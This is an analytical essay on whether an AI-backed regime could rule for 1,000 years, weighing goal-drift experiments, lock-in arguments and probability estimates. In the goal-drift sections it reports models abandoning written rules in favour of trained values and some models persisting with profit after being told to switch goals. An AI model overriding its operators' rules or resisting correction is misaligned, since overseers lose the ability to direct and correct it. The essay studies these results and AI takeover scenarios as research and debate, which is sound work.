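The models did worse in another test, which instructed them to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost entirely on target even after 64. The models were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks they already owned than to buy new ones. Arike and colleagues think the models were mostly copying their own earlier behaviour, though the evidence is only suggestive.

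Claude 3.5 Sonnet's investment decisions did not drift in any of its 240 runs of these goal-switching tests. By the rule of three, the true rate of drift could still be as high as 1.25% per run. At that rate, a system doing one such task a day would drift four or five times a year. A regime that had to last 1,000 years would need far greater reliability than an experiment of this size could demonstrate.

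*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when each model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Most of the models recovered much better in a different simulation, where they ranked hospital patients.

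This complicates the plan to reload an unaltered original. The original would have to learn what had happened since its creators stored it, and if it learned this from the records of drifted systems, it might drift too. Giving several copies different summaries would not help much if all the summaries came from the same records. The regime would do better to give the original raw facts, although somebody would still have to choose which ones.

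Sticking to an old goal can also be a fault. Menon and colleagues changed the instructed goal from profit to low emissions halfway through some runs. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A ruler who discovered a mistake in his original orders to an AI could have the same trouble correcting it.

Values acquired in training can also override written orders. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, by Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), three models wrote software under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. The code contained comments with arguments for breaking the rule. When the rule favoured speed, GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often, and did so in every run by the ninth of 12 tasks. It hardly ever broke the opposite rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the speed rule, but in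 the other tests it often abandoned rules that went against privacy or security. Grok Code Fast 1 mostly obeyed, though under pressure it sometimes gave up privacy for more useful data.

A ruler would therefore do better to train his own aims into an AI system than to buy one trained on somebody else's values and give it a rulebook. These experiments provide little evidence about how long such aims would last, because the systems got their goals from written instructions rather than training, and the longest runs simulated less than twenty years of trading.

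### Designing the next generation

A regime could also try to control what future generations want. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AI systems, whose designers can choose their preferences. He thinks parents or governments will probably be able to do the same for human children eventually. He thinks a dictatorship whose population is designed to approve of its ruler is much more likely than the kind people tend to imagine, whose subjects secretly hate it. Such a regime would not need to watch anybody, because it would know nobody would rebel.

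Caplan suggested a cruder version in 2008. In a passage from his chapter, which he reprinted on Econlib, he notes that political views are partly heritable and that a totalitarian regime could use genetic tests to exclude unsuitable people. He thinks the technology is dangerous only if governments control it, and he welcomes its use by parents. MacAskill is more worried about parents using it, because a free society could also fix its current moral views in place if everyone designed their children to share them.

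Designing people would be a slow way to secure a regime. People born before the practice began would be around for most of a century, and the regime would have to survive them by other means. It could screen its future leaders much sooner. 80,000 Hours warns that better lie detectors could help a regime avoid hiring officials who do not believe in its ideology. Such screening might not have saved the Soviet Union, because Gorbachev could have passed a lie-detector test in 1985 if Caplan is right that he did not foresee where his reforms would lead.

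AI might also narrow people's opinions without anyone planning it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues describe a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then train on text those users wrote under the models' influence. The researchers reproduced this effect in simulations. In records of real ChatGPT conversations, they also found that the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower.

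The drop fits their hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a new version may also attract different users or change what people use it for. Even if the loop is real, it might not help a ruler, because people could converge on the opinion that he should go. A regime that controlled how the models were trained could steer the loop in its own favour, but then it would be shaping opinion deliberately, as regimes already do through schools and television.

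### Miller's dilemma

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that an oppressive AI regime could last. In *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, a 2022 forum post, he points out that living things in conflict, such as predators and prey, keep adapting to each other. He argues that people under such a regime would likewise keep looking for its weaknesses and eventually find some. In his view, the regime would be a "sitting duck" if its values never changed, but if they changed fast enough to keep up, it would no longer be the same regime.

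A regime can adapt its methods and keep its aims. A chess program changes its plan after every move by its opponent, but its goal is always to win. An AI system could likewise invent new kinds of surveillance for centuries while still serving its founder's goals. Miller's argument does not rule this out, because Miller only assumes that goals and methods must change together.

However, the experiments on goal drift give him some support. Arike and colleagues found that drift occurred mainly when a model had to change its behaviour, and that models under pressure could keep to their goal by repeating what they had done before. For those models, at least, adapting partly conflicted with staying faithful to the goal. But the conflict was very weak in the best of them, so it may be a flaw that engineers can remove.

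Miller's dilemma also depends on what counts as the same regime. He describes how sharply the Chinese Communist Party's policies have changed from decade to decade, but one reader objected that the party has always claimed unlimited power. If a regime only has to stay in power to count as the same one, a government that gave up its founder's values could still pass the 1,000-year test, though its subjects might be much better or worse off than the founder intended.

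Biological evolution might be fast enough to matter within 1,000 years, although another reply holds that it is too slow. Miller asks about a hundred generations or more, and 1,000 years is only about 40. Breeders estimate how much a trait changes per generation by multiplying its heritability by the difference between the parents' average and the population's. Suppose resistance to authority has a heritability of 0.3, and the people who have children are, on average, 0.05 standard deviations more resistant than the population. Average resistance would then rise by 0.015 standard deviations per generation, or 0.6 over 1,000 years, making a typical person about as resistant as someone at the 73rd percentile today.

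That might cause a regime some trouble, but it would have centuries to notice and respond. The change could also go the other way, since a regime that jails or kills rebels leaves them with fewer children. Evolution would matter much more to the institutions in *AGI and Lock-in* that are supposed to last for millions of years.

People can also adapt without any change in their genes. Chinese internet users have often replaced a banned word within days with one that sounds similar. This makes the dilemma much more serious over 1,000 years, because a regime would constantly have to respond to new tricks. The outcome would depend on whether its AI systems learned faster than its subjects did. One reader of Miller's post suggested that AI could develop so quickly that humans could compete with it no better than other mammals can compete with us.

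Another reader compared rebels to cancer cells, which animals have suppressed for hundreds of millions of years. But the comparison offers a ruler limited comfort, because cancer still causes about one in six human deaths, and animals have lasted this long by starting again from a single cell in every generation. Reloading an original AI system would be a similar fresh start, but people who had spent years learning how to get around the previous copy would keep what they had learned.

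Miller also asks why a powerful AI regime would keep subjects at all. When a reader compared such subjects to farm animals, he replied that people will stop raising animals for meat once they can grow meat more cheaply without them. A regime that no longer needed human labour might likewise find it easier to get rid of people than to oppress them forever. That would make permanent oppression less likely, but only because the regime might get rid of its subjects instead, which would be worse.

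## Looking for causes of ending that remain or are new

Hitler's promised thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years. He was 56 when he died, most of his army fought on until the last weeks, and he never gave up his aims. Freedom from ageing, perfectly loyal soldiers and unchanging values would have done little to save his regime, because his enemies had far more people, oil and factories. Similarly, Aztec warriors defended their capital, Tenochtitlan, for months in 1521, but the Spanish had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had killed an emperor the year before.

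An army of AI systems might have saved either regime if its enemies had nothing similar. But if rival states have equally good AI, there is no obvious reason for foreign defeat to become rarer. In the invented example of 100 regime endings, foreign defeat contributed 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk. If AI removed every cause but that one, a regime would have about a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

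### Richer and freer neighbours

Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without fighting it. A totalitarian state has to let in the influence of freer and richer neighbours or fall behind them. Caplan pointed out on Econlib in 2005 that this influence also reaches the state's future leaders, and Gorbachev was one of those it reached.

AI could get a ruler out of this dilemma. AI systems could study foreign technology without envying foreign living standards, and a successor built to share the ruler's goals would not stop believing in them. If values did not drift, the neighbours' wealth would be dangerous mainly because it pays for weapons.

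Caplan treats contact with foreigners as a threat only some of the time. According to a passage in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the citizens of Oceania, one of its three superstates, might lose their fear and hatred if they met foreigners. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, Caplan doubts that this would seriously endanger the system and thinks the leaders are just paranoid. His two views are compatible if disillusioned officials can bring down a regime and disillusioned citizens usually can't.

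Rivals can also help a regime. An essay from the Mises Institute contends that the endless cold war in Orwell's novel allowed the superstates to impose totalitarian rule. A history of the Soviet collapse from San José State University describes both effects. The arms race took a larger share of output than the Soviet economy could spare, so Moscow called it off, and then the public no longer had a foreign threat as a reason to put up with the regime. A world government would have no arms race to fund, but it also couldn't use a foreign threat to justify its rule. That justification would matter much less to a ruler with AI enforcers, because such a ruler would not need the public's consent.

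### Ruling without dangerous rivals

A regime would have little to fear from foreign armies if it governed the whole world or was so strong that no other state could catch up. It might also be safe among equally strong states if defence became much easier than attack. The case for permanence depends on at least one of these conditions holding for 1,000 years.

*AGI and Lock-in* claims only that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one. It points out that the technology to run one is recent, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence about the future. The bigger obstacle is agreement, since states can't be sure that others will keep a bargain. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that states could jointly build AI systems to serve a compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. MacAskill proposes something similar in his Forethought essay,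 but notes that each side would have to verify the goals of the other's military and police AI. That would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has now.

The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that existing forms of government seem to become less competent as they get larger, and that a world government using them "probably wouldn't last long". He makes an exception for futarchy, his own proposal, in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A futarchy whose main goal was to preserve itself might be good at preventing rivals. AI administrators could be another exception, since they might coordinate better than human officials.

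A world government would also turn some foreign threats into domestic ones. If a province broke away with part of the army, the regime would have a foreign rival again. This risk depends largely on whether the regime's AI forces would all stay under one command.

A dominant power would not need the others to agree. MacAskill expects that AI could speed up its own development so much that a small lead would soon become decisive. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggests in *Weak point in “most important century”* that whoever automates science a few months before anyone else could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead. Hanson has long been sceptical of such sudden takeoffs.

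Even a real lead may not result in domination. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A dominant power that leaves its rivals alone has to stay ahead of them indefinitely. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that such a power might have to ban AI better than its own, particularly if it had chosen a less capable design with more stable goals. The ban would be hard to enforce in countries it did not control.

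If defence became much easier than attack, a regime would not have to dominate others to survive. MacAskill thinks settling space could bring this about, if distance made each star system very hard to conquer. But the advantage would have to survive every later invention, and the advantage that castles and trenches gave defenders did not.

Nuclear weapons are the best current example of a strong deterrent to invasion. No foreign army has overthrown the government of a country that had them. But the nine countries that now have them have held them for a combined total of only about 500 years. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with an annual risk of up to 0.6%, more than eight times the 0.07% that gives a regime an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. The Soviet regime also fell with tens of thousands of warheads intact, so safety from invasion is not enough to keep a regime in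 power.

### Decay without competition

Removing a regime's rivals might create a new danger. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that large software systems become more tangled and harder to change with age, and that their owners usually end up replacing them. Laws also grow more complicated, and industries with very few firms tend to innovate less. He asks whether a world government would decay in the same way. With no outside competition, its politicians would be freer to fight each other over money and positions, and there would be no other government to show what they were doing wrong.

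Hanson presents this as a question. His evidence for political decay is the repeated rise and fall of empires, and he later added the finding by Scheffer and colleagues that states grow more fragile with age. But that increase in fragility levelled off, and Arbesman and Ciliberti did not find it. Hanson also notes that old firms grow more slowly than young ones but are no more likely to die in a given year.

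A regime can also decay without ending. An ageing firm may close because customers prefer a competitor, but a world government would have no competitor. *AGI and Lock-in* expresses especially high confidence in stability for millions of years on Earth, because even a completely stagnant civilisation could achieve it. A regime could therefore decay for centuries and still pass the 1,000-year test, as long as it kept its weapons working. The danger is that a decaying regime would handle an emergency badly.

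### After the last invention

New technology has often upset regimes that seemed secure, but it could no longer do so at technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent. MacAskill expects discoveries to become rarer well before then, as fewer remain to be made.

It is hard to say how far away technological maturity is, or how a regime would know it had arrived. A century without a major invention might mean that there was nothing left to find, or only that researchers had looked in the wrong places. Inventions would probably come much faster before they stopped. MacAskill expects AGI to compress a huge amount of technological change into years or decades. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if wars and shifts in power sped up too, a single year could bring a great deal of turmoil. Maturity is therefore a reason to expect low risk eventually, but the period before it could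 be the most dangerous any regime has faced.

A ruler could instead halt research, much as Tokugawa Japan suppressed guns until foreigners arrived. A world government would have no foreign rivals, but it would have to detect every secret laboratory, and without doing the research itself, it would know less about what a hidden group might invent.

*AGI and Lock-in* has a stronger reply. Inventions have usually changed who rules when the competing groups were fairly evenly matched. If one group already controlled nearly all the world's wealth and AI, a new invention would have to be extremely powerful to let anyone else overtake it. This argument is plausible for most inventions, such as a better engine or a cheaper drug, but less convincing for a weapon that a few people could build in secret.

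### Disasters and shared failures

Natural disasters are a minor problem over 1,000 years. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Toby Ord's estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of wiping out humanity or causing a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. At that rate, the chance would be about 0.1% over 1,000 years but about 63% over a million years, which matters for the paper's claims about much longer periods. But an AI-run civilisation should be hardier than ours. Human diseases would not infect it, and if dust from an asteroid or a supervolcano blocked the sun for years, it could run on nuclear power.

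Much smaller disasters have helped to end regimes. In November 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in East Pakistan. Anger at the military government's slow response helped a Bengali nationalist party win the election a month later. After a civil war and an Indian invasion, East Pakistan became Bangladesh and Pakistan's military ruler resigned. The cyclone contributed to this outcome through a rebellion and a war, so a regime that had eliminated those causes would have little to fear from a similar storm. Internal conflict is a greater danger to a human ruling party. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 2*, Caplan tells a reader that he would expect factional conflict to destabilise most totalitarian regimes long before an asteroid did.

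Failures that strike every copy of a system at once are more worrying, and machines are particularly prone to them. A regime can protect its software against fires and earthquakes by keeping copies in many places, but this doesn't help if the copies share a fault. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and a regime that relied on AI technicians running on the same software would have lost them too.

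The regime could update its machines a few at a time, keep some permanently offline, and use several designs, although different designs might also have slightly different goals. Finnveden and colleagues see the same weakness in having one authority interpret the founder's wishes, and suggest using several and settling their disagreements in advance. They think computer viruses are unlikely to evolve by accident, because digital error correction removes the copying mistakes that evolution depends on. A deliberate attack would be harder to rule out, whether the attacker wanted to destroy the AI forces or seize them.

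Nobody knows how often such failures would happen in a state run by AI. If one bad enough to end the regime happened once every 1,000 years on average, the regime would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, even with no other dangers.

### Bacteria, firms and aliens

Hanson's main objection to permanence is in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He reads MacAskill as arguing that AGI systems will have stable values because they are immortal, and that someone will use them to take over the world. Hanson replies that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Biologists long thought individual bacteria were immortal, but bacteria still compete with each other, and it is easy to imagine immortal AI systems doing the same. Firms, cities and nations can also survive indefinitely, but their values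 often change a great deal. Software can last indefinitely too, but people keep altering it and it tends to rot.

Hanson is right that immortality alone wouldn't explain how one ruler takes over, since a world of undying rulers could have as many wars as ours. His examples of changing values are weaker. Firms and nations change partly because new people replace old ones, which an immortal membership would prevent, and software changes mostly because its owners want it to. His observation that people's values change within a single lifetime is a better comparison with an AI system that keeps learning. *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't rely on immortality alone. It adds resets, supervision and constant testing, but these would also have to work.

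Hanson also points out that a power ruling the whole Earth would meet competing alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly describes aliens as the most likely threat to an otherwise stable civilisation, and predicts that first contact is billions of years away. This is a good objection to the claim that a regime could last forever, but it doesn't affect the 1,000-year test.

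### Karnofsky's weak point

Karnofsky takes the possibility of permanent rule seriously, but he lists lock-in among the weak points of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He calls his original treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and says it had no thorough technical report behind it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most of the reasons past rulers could not keep things as they were, including death, generational change, natural events and a government's limited knowledge of what is going on. The exception is competition between societies. A government with total control at home could still face attack from abroad, and better technology would help the attacker as well as the defender.

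He offers three replies. The first society to automate science might gain such a lead that it absorbs or disarms the rest. Seeing that risk, the great powers might divide up the galaxy and promise not to invade each other's share. Or space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. Any of these could happen, but he does not claim to show that one will.

Riedel later developed his notes into a much fuller case as a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* fills many of the gaps in Karnofsky's account of how an institution could preserve its goals. It does much less to address competition, because its central scenario starts with an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Competition therefore remains a weak point, as Karnofsky identified.

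Continued competition might not be good. Karnofsky thinks it could fill the galaxy with the most aggressive and hard-working beings, who might do little except fight for resources. Regimes would keep ending, but life under them might hardly change.

He also argues that free societies might get more and more chances to fall into lock-in, while a society that fell into it might never get out. This assumes that some regimes are permanent, which the sceptic disputes. But a weaker version of the argument doesn't need that assumption. Suppose a world regime of this kind has a 0.1% chance of arising in any year without one, and a 0.1% chance of ending in any year with one. No such regime would be permanent, but in the long run the world would still spend about half its time under one.

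### Surviving long enough to become safe

Most of the protections described so far would take time to build. *AGI and Lock-in* does not claim that very stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI arrives. At first, a new regime would have human officers, foreign enemies and AI systems it had not tested for long, so it could fail before its long-term protections were in place. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) notes that even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely survived more than a few decades, and predicts that anyone who wants to rule permanently will face "formidable barriers".

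In his Forethought essay, MacAskill explains how a regime might get through this period. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will last another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime could then become permanent without having the technology for permanent rule at the start.

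The outcome depends on what "very probably" means. If the leaders had a 95% chance of surviving each stage, they would have about a 70% chance of surviving the seven stages needed to pass 1,000 years. But if the chance of failure stayed at 5% per stage, they would eventually lose power. To have a real chance of never losing it, they would have to make each stage safer than the last.

The calculation is easier if the risk falls smoothly. Suppose a regime starts with an annual risk of ending of 4%, and this risk halves every ten years. The chance of surviving is e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total of all the risk the regime will ever face. A quantity that halves every ten years adds up to its starting value times 10/ln 2, or about 14.4. So

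*H* = 0.04 × 14.4 ≈ 0.577, and e^(−0.577) ≈ 0.56.

The regime has about a 56% chance of never ending. Its total future risk equals only 14.4 years of risk at the starting rate. If the risk stayed at 4%, *H* would grow without limit and the chance of never ending would be zero. The table shows that small changes in the assumptions greatly change the chance of never ending.

| How the 4% risk changes | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of never ending |
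|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Practically zero | Zero |
| Halves every 10 years | 56% | 56% |
| Halves every 20 years | 32% | 32% |
| Halves every 50 years | 6% | 6% |
| Halves every 10 years, but never falls below 0.1% | 22% | Zero |
| Halves after 10 years, then after 20 more, then after 40 more, and so on | 16% | Zero |

If the risk fell only at the end of each decade instead of smoothly, the 56% chance of never ending would drop to 45%, because the regime would spend longer at the higher rates. If the risk fell smoothly, a quarter of such regimes would end within ten years, accounting for more than half of all failures. A regime that survived for 30 years would have a 93% chance of never ending. A long list of regimes that ended young is therefore compatible with some later ones lasting indefinitely, which weakens the inference from past regimes to future ones.

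It is hard to explain why the risk would keep halving. After a century, the risk from all causes combined, including foreign attack and shared software faults, would have to be about 1 in 25,000 a year. The regime could not learn from experience whether it had succeeded, because it would get no warning of a danger it had overlooked. Sandberg found that a dictator's risk of losing power falls at first and then slowly rises. Ageing explains part of that rise, so an ageless ruler might avoid some of it, but no known state or regime has had a risk that kept falling for centuries. The row with a lower limit of 0.1% may therefore be more realistic than the one that gives 56%.

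*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill 2025), a later post, repeats the argument. A reader objected that it holds the leaders' motives constant, when they might use their first ten secure years to relax instead of preparing for the next 20. MacAskill hopes in the post that decision-makers who agree to a short pause for reflection will realise they need a longer one, so he evidently thinks people in power can change their minds. A ruler who might do so would have more chances to give up some control the longer he stayed in office, but an AI system built to hold him to his original aims would take those chances away.

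## Putting the judgements together in one estimate

Published estimates of the probability of lasting totalitarian or AI-backed rule range from 1 in 30,000 to more than 50%. They conflict less than this range suggests, because they are estimates of different things.

### What each published figure is about

In a 2008 passage that he reprinted on Econlib, Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. Such a government could emerge as late as 3008, so nobody could rule it out before then. He also gave conditional estimates, which 80,000 Hours quotes. He put the probability at 3% if genetic screening for personality became cheap and parents were free to use it as they liked, and at 10% if it became cheap and governments regulated it extensively. His estimates varied far more with the number of countries,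 from 0.1% if that number did not fall to 25% if it fell to one.

Stephen Clare's 2024 profile of stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours estimates the risk over roughly the next century. He multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that somebody tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage and succeed, which gives about 0.3%, or 1 in 330. In an 80,000 Hours newsletter, he puts the chance at "much less than 1%" and says that others have gone as high as 5%, presumably meaning Caplan. Clare counts smaller outcomes than Caplan does, since one large country under permanent totalitarian rule would qualify. He also defines "stable" loosely, as anything from centuries to forever.

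Althaus, who writes about malevolent and fanatical leaders, quoted Clare's estimate as about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours says it revised the profile after feedback, so the figure may have risen about ninetyfold between versions. Althaus agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control most of humanity's future. But he thinks there is perhaps a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial part of it and cause enormous suffering indefinitely. One of his reasons is that autocracies often cooperate, so other countries might not unite against a rising one as Clare expects.

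The highest figures are for feasibility. Leaving aliens aside, *AGI and Lock-in* judges it more likely than not that a society, not necessarily a tyranny, could be made stable for a trillion years. It says the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking over. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. The expected variance falls by a third if this century has a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise changes nothing. It also falls by a third if this century is certain to move the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21, in one direction or the other, without settling the outcome. His estimate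 is therefore not the same as a one-in-three chance of lock-in, and much of the reduction could come from good institutions that last.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, taken in May and June, of what AI experts and others predicted about the rise of authoritarian regimes. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the index the survey used, and the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. But the median expert also gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of the other eight would have joined them by then. The forecasts do not cover how long those governments would last, and a government that counts as authoritarian on this index may be far from totalitarian.

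Other writers combine lasting tyranny with different disasters or give no number. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that if the first AI systems humans can no longer stop do not wipe humanity out, there is a 30% chance that something else will permanently curtail human potential. The 30% covers partly misaligned AI, AI loyal to a regime with abhorrent values, nuclear war and engineered disease, and he does not break it down. He also thinks a completely secure dictator would have little reason to be brutal, so some permanent dictatorships might not count towards the 30%. In *Extreme power concentration*, a newer 80,000 Hours profile, Rose Hadshar considers the chance that a handful of people will make all the important decisions about the future. She calls it "high enough to be very concerning" but "far from guaranteed".

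### Why an average would mean nothing

Some of these differences can be adjusted for. If Caplan's 5% were spread evenly over the 1,000 years in which the government could emerge, it would come to about 0.5% per century. Clare's estimate for one century is 0.3%, so a sixteenfold gap shrinks to less than twofold. (An even spread is doubtful, since anyone who expects AGI soon would put more of the risk in this century.)

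The other judgements cannot be adjusted this way because they are about different things. A 50% chance that something is possible cannot be averaged with a 0.3% chance that it happens, and a change in variance cannot be averaged with either. It is better to choose one event and estimate its probability from the start.

### Three inputs

Take the event to be that, within the next hundred years, a regime arises that goes on to rule for 1,000 years with AI's help. Its probability can be estimated from three inputs:

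1. The chance that a suitable regime arises. It must control AGI, intend to keep power indefinitely, and be strong enough that no rival could quickly remove it.
2. The chance, given such a regime, that AI removes all three human causes of ending: rulers who die, enforcers who refuse orders, and new generations with new values.
3. The chance, given both of those, that the remaining risk is low enough for the regime to last 1,000 years. Foreign attack, seizure of the AI forces and shared software failures all belong here.

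Multiplying all three probabilities gives the chance of permanent rule. Multiplying only the last two gives the chance that such a regime would last once it existed, which is what the historical induction is about. Here are three invented readers' estimates.

| Reader | Regime arises | AI removes the human causes | Remaining risk allows 1,000 years | Such a regime would last | Permanent rule happens |
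|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 2% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Undecided | 10% | 30% | 30% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Worried | 20% | 60% | 70% | 42% | 8.4% |

Even the worried reader thinks permanent rule is unlikely, and that such a regime would be more likely to end within 1,000 years than to last that long. But a 42% chance of lasting 1,000 years is very different from 0.5%, and the final column alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement is about how long such a regime would last.

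The last input in Clare's calculation, 5%, combines the chance of beating rivals with the chance of staying in power afterwards. He says it is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. Someone could reach the same 5% by giving a would-be dictator a 10% chance of winning and a 50% chance of staying in power after that. So the 0.3% total is not evidence that a regime would fall after winning.

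A world government more or less requires the number of countries to fall to one, so nearly all of Caplan's 5% must come from that case. He gave 25% if the number did fall to one, so he must have thought that about 20% likely. The 25% covers both the world government being totalitarian and its lasting 1,000 years. Unless he expected several attempts, he must therefore have given a totalitarian world government at least a 25% chance of lasting that long, well above the undecided reader's estimate.

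### Which input matters most

Doubling any input doubles the product, so no input inherently has more influence, but reasonable people disagree more about some inputs than others. The next table starts from the undecided reader's 0.9% and replaces one input at a time.

| Input replaced | Total with the sceptic's value | Total with the worried reader's value |
|---|---|---|
| Regime arises | 0.18% | 1.8% |
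| AI removes the human causes | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Remaining risk allows 1,000 years | 0.15% | 2.1% |

The remaining risk changes the total most, by a factor of 14. The three readers are invented, and a different three could give a different order, but there are good reasons to expect wide disagreement about this risk. If it were constant, the sceptic's 5% would correspond to about 0.3% a year, the undecided reader's 30% to 0.12%, and the worried reader's 70% to 0.036%. Nobody has data that could distinguish between annual risks this small in a kind of state that has never existed.

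The record of past regimes affects each input differently. For the first input, the relevant record is the history of conquest. According to 80,000 Hours, the Mongols controlled about 20% of the world's land and 30% of its people, the British Empire about a quarter of each, and communist regimes together about a third of the world's people in the mid-1980s. None of them controlled the whole world, which is a reason to keep the first input low, though for most of history nobody could have governed the whole planet.

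For the second input, past endings show which causes AI would have to remove, but not whether it can. Judging that takes evidence about AI, such as whether systems keep their goals and whether anyone can secretly take control of them. For the third, the historical record helps with old dangers like invasion, but there is no record of how often a state run by AI loses control of its software. The sceptic's 0.3% a year happens to equal the rate that cause subtraction left in the invented example after every named cause was removed.

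### Regimes that keep an old weakness

The sum leaves out regimes that last 1,000 years although AI removes only some of the human causes. A ruling council might replace its soldiers with machines, for example, and still have mortal members who choose their own successors, much as the papacy does. To include such cases, let *b* be the second input, *c* the third, and *d* the chance of lasting 1,000 years when at least one human cause remains. The chance that a suitable regime lasts is then

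*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *d*.

If *d* is 1%, the worried reader's 42% barely changes and the undecided reader's 9% becomes 9.7%. The sceptic's estimate changes the most, nearly tripling from 0.5% to 1.4%, because the sceptic thinks 90% of suitable regimes would keep at least one of the old weaknesses. The totals in the first table leave out *d*, so each is a minimum.

The historical record is most relevant here, because these regimes would still face some of the old dangers. At the old rate of 2% a year, *d* would be practically zero. At 0.2% it would be 13.5%, and the sceptic's estimate of the chance that a suitable regime lasts would rise to nearly 13%. A sceptic who relies on the record therefore has to argue that partial automation would not cut the risk anywhere near tenfold.

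### Mistakes in combining the inputs

The third input already assumes that AI has removed coups, successions and changes of heart as causes of a regime's end, so only endings from other causes should affect it. Suppose the undecided reader has settled on 30% for this input, then cuts it to 3% because every regime so far has ended. The cut reduces the total tenfold, but it counts the record twice, because many of those regimes fell to the causes already removed. People who fear permanent rule can double-count in the other direction, by raising both the second and third inputs because robots would not mutiny.

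**Treating the inputs as independent.** The second and third inputs are conditional, so they should describe worlds where a suitable regime has already arisen. If AI turns out to be easy to control, both seizing power with it and keeping that power will probably be easier.

To see how much this can matter, imagine someone who thinks each of the three readers is equally likely to be right. The average of their totals is 3.1%. Averaging each input across the readers and then multiplying gives only 1.2%, because this ignores the fact that the reader with the highest value for one input also has the highest for the others. (Averaging the readers' totals is legitimate because, unlike the published figures, they all concern the same event.)

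The effect on durability is just as large. The simple average of 0.5%, 9% and 42% is about 17%. But if a suitable regime arose, that would be evidence for the worried reader's view, because the worried reader thought it ten times as likely as the sceptic did. Allowing for this raises the chance that the regime would last to 29%. The way a regime arose could also make it less likely to last, since a group that won by rushing untested AI into its army might be especially likely to lose control of it.

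Splitting the path into more steps makes the mistake worse. Ten steps with an 80% chance each multiply to 11%, and the same method can make almost any outcome look unlikely. Some critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. If the steps tend to succeed together, the later ones should have much higher probabilities once the earlier ones have happened.

*AGI and Lock-in* judges that very long stability is more likely than not to be possible. Entering 50% or more as the third input on that basis would confuse feasibility with likelihood, because a real regime could fail to build what is possible. If there were a 60% chance that 1,000 years of rule was feasible, and a regime had a one-in-four chance of achieving it if so, the third input would be 15%. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they argue from a low total, such as Clare's 0.3%, that permanent rule is impossible.
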